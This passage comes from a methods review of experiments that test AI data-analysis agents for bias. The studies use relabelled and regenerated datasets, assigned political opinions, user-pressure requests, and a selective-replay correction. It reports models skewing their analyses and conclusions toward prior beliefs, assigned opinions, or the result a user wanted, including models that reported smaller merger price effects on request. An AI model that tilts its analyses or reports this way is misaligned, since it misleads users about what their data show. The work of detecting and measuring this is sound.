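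| Gunsilius and colleagues, November | Which part of the data the agent receives | The original effect, or none in test runs |

In one file described earlier, Zhang and Li did reverse a comparison by making the RHO gene more active in cone cells than in rods. This contradicts settled biology, so an agent has good reason to doubt it. The four experiments in the table mostly compare an effect with no effect, or keep the effect and change what surrounds it.

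### Identical numbers under different labels

Yang gave agents the same numbers with one of three descriptions. The medical task used the 20,000 synthetic health records described earlier, in which an exposure raises the risk of throat cancer. The description called the exposure COVID-19 vaccination for some agents, alcohol for others, and only "exposure X" for the rest.

In the second task, agents looked for fraud in election results from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. Fraud had added about 0.9 percentage points to the winner's margin, and agents had to say whether it had added more than 0.5 points. In the third, they judged whether an attacker was more likely than not to win a conflict in 2028. The attacker was China (against Taiwan), Turkey (against Cyprus) or an unnamed state. The evidence came from 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulations, and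 the true probability was 58%. In all three tasks, different defensible choices led to different answers.

Yang tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each one analysed ten versions of each dataset five times under each label, for a total of 1,800 runs. When questioned separately beforehand, all four rated alcohol as the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination as the least likely, and rated fraud as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States.

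Their conclusions mostly followed these beliefs, most strongly in the medical task. Claude concluded that the exposure was harmful 84 percentage points more often when it was alcohol than when it was a vaccine. The gap was 70 points for Gemini and 88 for GLM, which found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of vaccine runs. The exposure was equally harmful in both cases, so most vaccine runs reached the wrong answer.

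Yang also examined how the agents reached their conclusions, because unequal conclusions alone don't show a double standard. An agent with different priors may rationally end up with different beliefs.

### When the same mistake helps the other side

In the medical task, adjusting for doctor visits and medication recorded after the exposure is a mistake because it hides some or all of the harm. Yang identified the first command in which each agent fitted the correct model, without these later variables, and counted the commands it ran afterwards. Claude ran an average of 1.1 further commands in alcohol runs and 4.5 in vaccine runs. Its final preferred model included the later variables in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs.

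This looks like bias, but a single dataset can't rule out an innocent explanation. Vaccinated people may see doctors more often, and doctors find more cancers in people they see. For this reason, an agent might adjust for doctor visits whenever the exposure is a vaccine, regardless of how that changes the result.

Yang's second medical dataset, also described earlier, can distinguish an agent with a fixed belief about vaccines and doctor visits from one that favours expected results. It has the same columns but no true effect, and the same mistake, adjusting, creates a false harm. An agent with the fixed belief should still adjust more often in vaccine runs. An agent that favours expected results should now adjust more often in alcohol runs, because adjusting produces the harm it expects. Yang ran this version 600 times.

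The table shows how often each agent preferred a model with the later variables. The last column takes the vaccine share minus the alcohol share in the harmful data, then subtracts the same difference in the no-effect data. This subtraction cancels out the effect of any fixed belief about vaccines that shifts both differences by the same amount.

| Agent | Harmful, alcohol | Harmful, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine | Change between designs (points) |
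|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. If the runs are independent, the three nonzero changes have standard errors between 6 and 11 points, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Only Gemini and GLM reversed their preference. Claude often used the mistaken adjustment to explain away an unexpected harm, but never to produce an expected one. But its behaviour doesn't fit a fixed rule about vaccines, because such a rule would have led it to adjust in the no-effect data as well.

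The number of commands is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. All four agents ran more commands in vaccine runs when the data showed harm, and three ran more in alcohol runs when the data showed no effect. But Claude's reversal was tiny, at 1.65 commands for alcohol and 1.52 for the vaccine. Doing extra checks on a surprising result is also easier to defend than choosing a different model. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right.

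The choice of statistical model doesn't explain all the differences in Claude's conclusions. About a third of its vaccine runs on the harmful data ended with a model that left out the later variables, yet it found harm in at most 16% of vaccine runs. In the no-effect data, its average odds ratios were almost the same under every label, but it concluded that alcohol was harmful in 24% of runs and that the vaccine was harmful in none. Claude's beliefs apparently also affected how it turned an estimate into a yes or no. A prior can justify drawing different conclusions from similar estimates, but those conclusions would mislead a user who wanted to know what the data showed.

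GPT-5.6 Sol mostly did not show the pattern. Its yes-or-no answers on the harmful medical data and in the conflict task did not depend on the labels, although its election answers did to some extent. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results fitted its beliefs. It still made many mistakes on the no-effect data, where it wrongly found harm in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of exposure X runs and 32% of alcohol runs.

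Clearer instructions helped GLM, the only agent on which Yang tested them. The first version added a sentence saying that the goal was the total causal effect of the exposure. The second also made it clearer that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

| Instructions | Found harm, vaccine | Found harm, alcohol | Gap (points) | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 | 0.41 |
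| Goal stated | 28% | 100% | 72 | 0.33 |
| Goal and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 | 0.15 |

The flipped-outcome test has to leave agents some freedom, or there will be no bias to measure. But if the instructions are vague about the estimand, agents may disagree simply because they are answering different questions. A reasonable compromise is to state the estimand and let agents choose the covariates.

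### Relabelling or regenerating

Relabelling keeps every number the same, including outliers and missing values, so neither version has a larger z or a giveaway artifact that the other lacks. However, a new label changes what the agent knows about the subject, including which covariates might be confounders. Yang therefore needed a second process to deal with the innocent explanation about doctor visits.

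Regenerating the data changes the finding but keeps the subject the same. The agent brings the same medical knowledge to both versions of the blood-pressure trial, and the columns mean the same things in each. This method requires all the work described in earlier sections, because the two versions must be equally realistic and strong.

The two methods also test different things. Relabelled data shows whether an agent treats the same finding differently when it concerns another subject, while regenerated data shows whether the agent treats opposite findings about one subject differently, which is what a flipped-outcome test measures. Swapping the labels of the two arms, as described earlier, is a special case because it produces a reversed dataset without changing any outcomes. The drug now appears to do harm.

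Labels are interchangeable only if the numbers are believable under each label. Yang's exposure has an intensity from 0 to 3, which could be vaccine doses or drinks per day but not cigarettes per day, because many smokers would report 10 or 20. The election data are harder to relabel because the first two elections were in 2012 and 2016 under the American label but in 2012 and 2013 under the Venezuelan one. The same change in votes therefore has to look normal over four years and over one year.

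Other columns can prevent relabelling. The trial's drug could be relabelled as a herbal extract, since patients can take either as a pill, but not as an operation if the file has pill counts. Relabelling also fails if one label makes the control group absurd, or if the agent recognizes the real study the numbers came from.

Combining the two methods is better than using either alone, if the budget allows. An experiment could present each of two drugs, one that the agent expects to work and one that it expects to do harm, with both the original and the reversed data. Comparing all four conditions removes any difference that arises only because the agent is more critical of one drug or one data file. Yang's medical task has this structure, but it uses data showing no effect instead of a reversed effect.

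Reversing the claim takes less work than rebuilding the data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) kept the data from a trial of whether AI assistance speeds up programmers, but reversed the direction of the original study's hypothesis. Evidence for one claim then counts against the other. But the agent still sees the same finding, so this tests its reaction to the claim, not to an opposite result. It also doesn't remove the agent's memory of the data. In pilot runs, some of their agents recalled published findings, such as those of a well-known study of football referees, instead of analysing the file.

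### Shuffled immigration data

Miao and colleagues assigned opinions to agents rather than relying on what the agents already believed. The study's main question was whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state. The data were survey answers from about 152,000 people in 46 countries, collected in five waves between 1985 and 2016. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty were told that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and another 20 that they were scientists who wanted much looser ones. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

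On the real data, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020. For a one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, agents in favour of immigration reported a change in welfare support 2 points more positive than agents opposed to it did. In an earlier study of the same question, human research teams with opposing views differed by 0.028.

Miao and colleagues then reshuffled six measures of immigration across about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, so any remaining relation between immigration and welfare support was due to chance. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned opinions, by 0.008, which is good evidence that those opinions affected the analysis.

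It would be wrong to conclude that real signal explains the other 60% of the original gap. The shuffle also broke several links that agents can exploit or notice:

- **Immigration and national conditions.** In real data, immigration goes with national income, unemployment, inequality and social spending, so an agent can move the estimate by choosing which of these to adjust for. After the shuffle, such choices matter much less.
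- **Immigration and a country's own history.** Immigrant shares usually change slowly. In the shuffled file, a country's share could go from 22% to 3% and back to 15%. Analyses that compare each country only with itself then have far more variation to work with.
- **Immigration and time.** Any worldwide trend in immigration disappears, so it matters less whether the agent adjusts for the survey year.

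If the program shuffled the six measures separately, it also broke the agreement between World Bank and United Nations figures for the same country. Some of these breaks reveal that the data were altered, since an agent that prints one country's history will see the jumps. An experimenter could avoid the jumps by moving each country's entire immigration history to another country with similar income that was in the same survey waves. This would allow fewer possible shuffles but make the file more realistic.

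The complete logs show how the agents' opinions affected their results. The two sides' estimates were nearly the same in the first round, but the gap grew as agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose a main finding. Two agents on opposite sides found almost the same negative relation in a simple regression. The agent opposed to immigration treated it as evidence, while the agent in favour suspected that it reflected differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself. Both reactions are defensible, which makes this kind of bias hard to detect in a single report. Across all four questions that Miao and colleagues studied, 86% of the final reports passed an AI review of their methods, with no significant difference between the sides.

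Newer models may not behave this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment on the real data with the original model and two later ones.

| Model | Significant result matching the assigned opinion | Difference in average z, opponents minus supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | +0.2 |

They also found that Miao and colleagues' distributed data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and had survey questions in some outcome columns, probably because of a faulty merge. Correcting the file made little difference to the results for Sonnet 4.6, and Gunsilius and colleagues suspect that the fault arose only in the distributed copy. Still, this kind of mistake can ruin a rebuilt dataset, and running the study's code on the file would not necessarily reveal it.

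Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. Asking agents to confirm the hypothesis had a much larger effect. The share that accepted it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under instructions that openly encouraged a search for supporting results than under the most sceptical instructions. Miao and colleagues' results may differ partly because they reminded their agents in every round to recall their perspective.

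### When the user wants a particular answer

Allen and Peterson varied what the user hoped to find and left the agent's opinions and the evidence unchanged. Their simulated hospital mergers, described earlier, raise prices by an average of 4.17% by the end of the period. In separate requests, they asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that hospitals do, or to show that hospitals do not. Fourteen models from four companies gave 2,160 responses in total.

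The most accurate models tended to shift their estimates most toward the result the user wanted. When a user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than they did after a neutral request. A request to show a rise usually increased their estimates. Newer models were generally more accurate after a neutral request, but their estimates were less stable when the user wanted a particular result.

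Allen and Peterson measured instability as

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate,

where the pressure is to find no rise. A model that reports 2% after a neutral request and 0.5% under pressure scores 0.75. The ratio becomes erratic when the neutral estimate is close to zero, and a conclusion of "no effect" counts as an estimate of zero. So a high score could mean that a model analysed the data differently, or that it ran much the same analysis and wrote the report the user asked for.

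Some evidence suggests that the analyses themselves changed. Allowing for the gradual build-up of the merger effect makes the estimate larger, but very few responses did this. Those that did came disproportionately from the strongest models when the user wanted to show a rise. These models could evidently do the better analysis, but did it more often when it helped the user's case.

Half the responses were about a relabelled copy of the data, in which hospitals became shops, cardiology became electronics and paediatrics became toys. The overall pattern was the same, so it did not depend on the data being about healthcare. The copy isn't perfectly realistic, because each shop has the seasonal pattern of the hospital it replaced. Toy sales therefore peak at different times of year in different shops, whereas real toy shops are busiest before Christmas. This flaw is the same for all three requests,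 so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them.

A greater limitation is that prices rise in every version of the dataset, so only a request to show no rise contradicts the data. In a reversed dataset, where mergers lower prices, a request to show a rise would contradict the data instead. The experimenter could then test whether models give in equally to both requests or whether some are particularly reluctant to report that mergers raise prices. The 14 models are also fairly old by now, and the results with assigned opinions are a reason not to assume that newer models behave the same way.

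### Replaying an agent on part of the data

An agent may prefer significant results regardless of their direction. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method to detect this, which they call selective replay. It works because an experimenter can restart an agent with no memory of its previous run and give it slightly different data:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value.
2. The experimenter draws many random subsamples and runs the agent's finished code on each.
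3. The experimenter sorts the subsamples into those where this code gives a p-value at least as small as the original and those where it does not.
4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses subsamples from both groups, without seeing the first analysis.
5. The experimenter counts how often it chooses the same analysis in each group.

An agent that ignores significance should choose the original analysis equally often in both groups. Let p be the original p-value, a₁ the share of matching choices in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the other. If there is no true effect, a fraction p of datasets would be favourable, so the agent would choose this analysis with overall probability p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. The selection multiplier is

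λ = a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀),

and the corrected p-value is λp.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request, supposedly from a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). In the replays, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. These rates give a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030.

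The agent led with the finding in 13 of 20 runs on the full data, even though it was unwelcome to the think tank. When the request came from the opposite political side, the agent led with it in 11 of 20 runs. The agent was responding to the strength of the result rather than to what the user wanted. In a flipped-outcome test with unequal z values, researchers could easily mistake this for a bias about immigration.

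Gunsilius and colleagues checked the method on data with no true effect. They shuffled the treatment column in two published experiments and added an imaginary treatment to a third, producing 102 datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of them. After correction, 6% were still significant, close to the 5% expected by chance.

The subsamples have to look like real datasets, just as a reversed dataset does. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the file and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers updated the codebook for every subsample. They also drew rows without replacement, because duplicate rows could change an agent's behaviour. For the immigration data, they kept or dropped whole countries rather than individual respondents.

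The researchers also used relabelling to check whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 was relying on memory. Its multiplier on the minimum-wage data was about 1, but it named the famous original study in 18.7% of its logs, so it may only have been repeating a method it remembered. After the researchers changed the variable names, scales, years and place names, the multiplier was still 1.01. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain why Claude's choice was so steady.

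Replay takes a lot of computation, and the immigration example alone took 1,000 extra runs. It also depends on the agent describing its own analysis accurately, because agents judge whether two analyses match. Matches can be rare when requests are open-ended. On simulated data, GPT-6-Luna repeated its original choice in 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others, which left wide uncertainty about the corrected p-values.

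Subsampling reverses an effect only by chance, but an experimenter could regenerate one dataset with the original effect and another with the effect reversed, then run the replays separately on each. If the agent favors significant results in either direction, the two multipliers should be similar. If it chooses an analysis of the original data mainly when the benefit is significant, but chooses the same analysis of the reversed data whether or not the harm is significant, only the multiplier for the original data will be well above 1.
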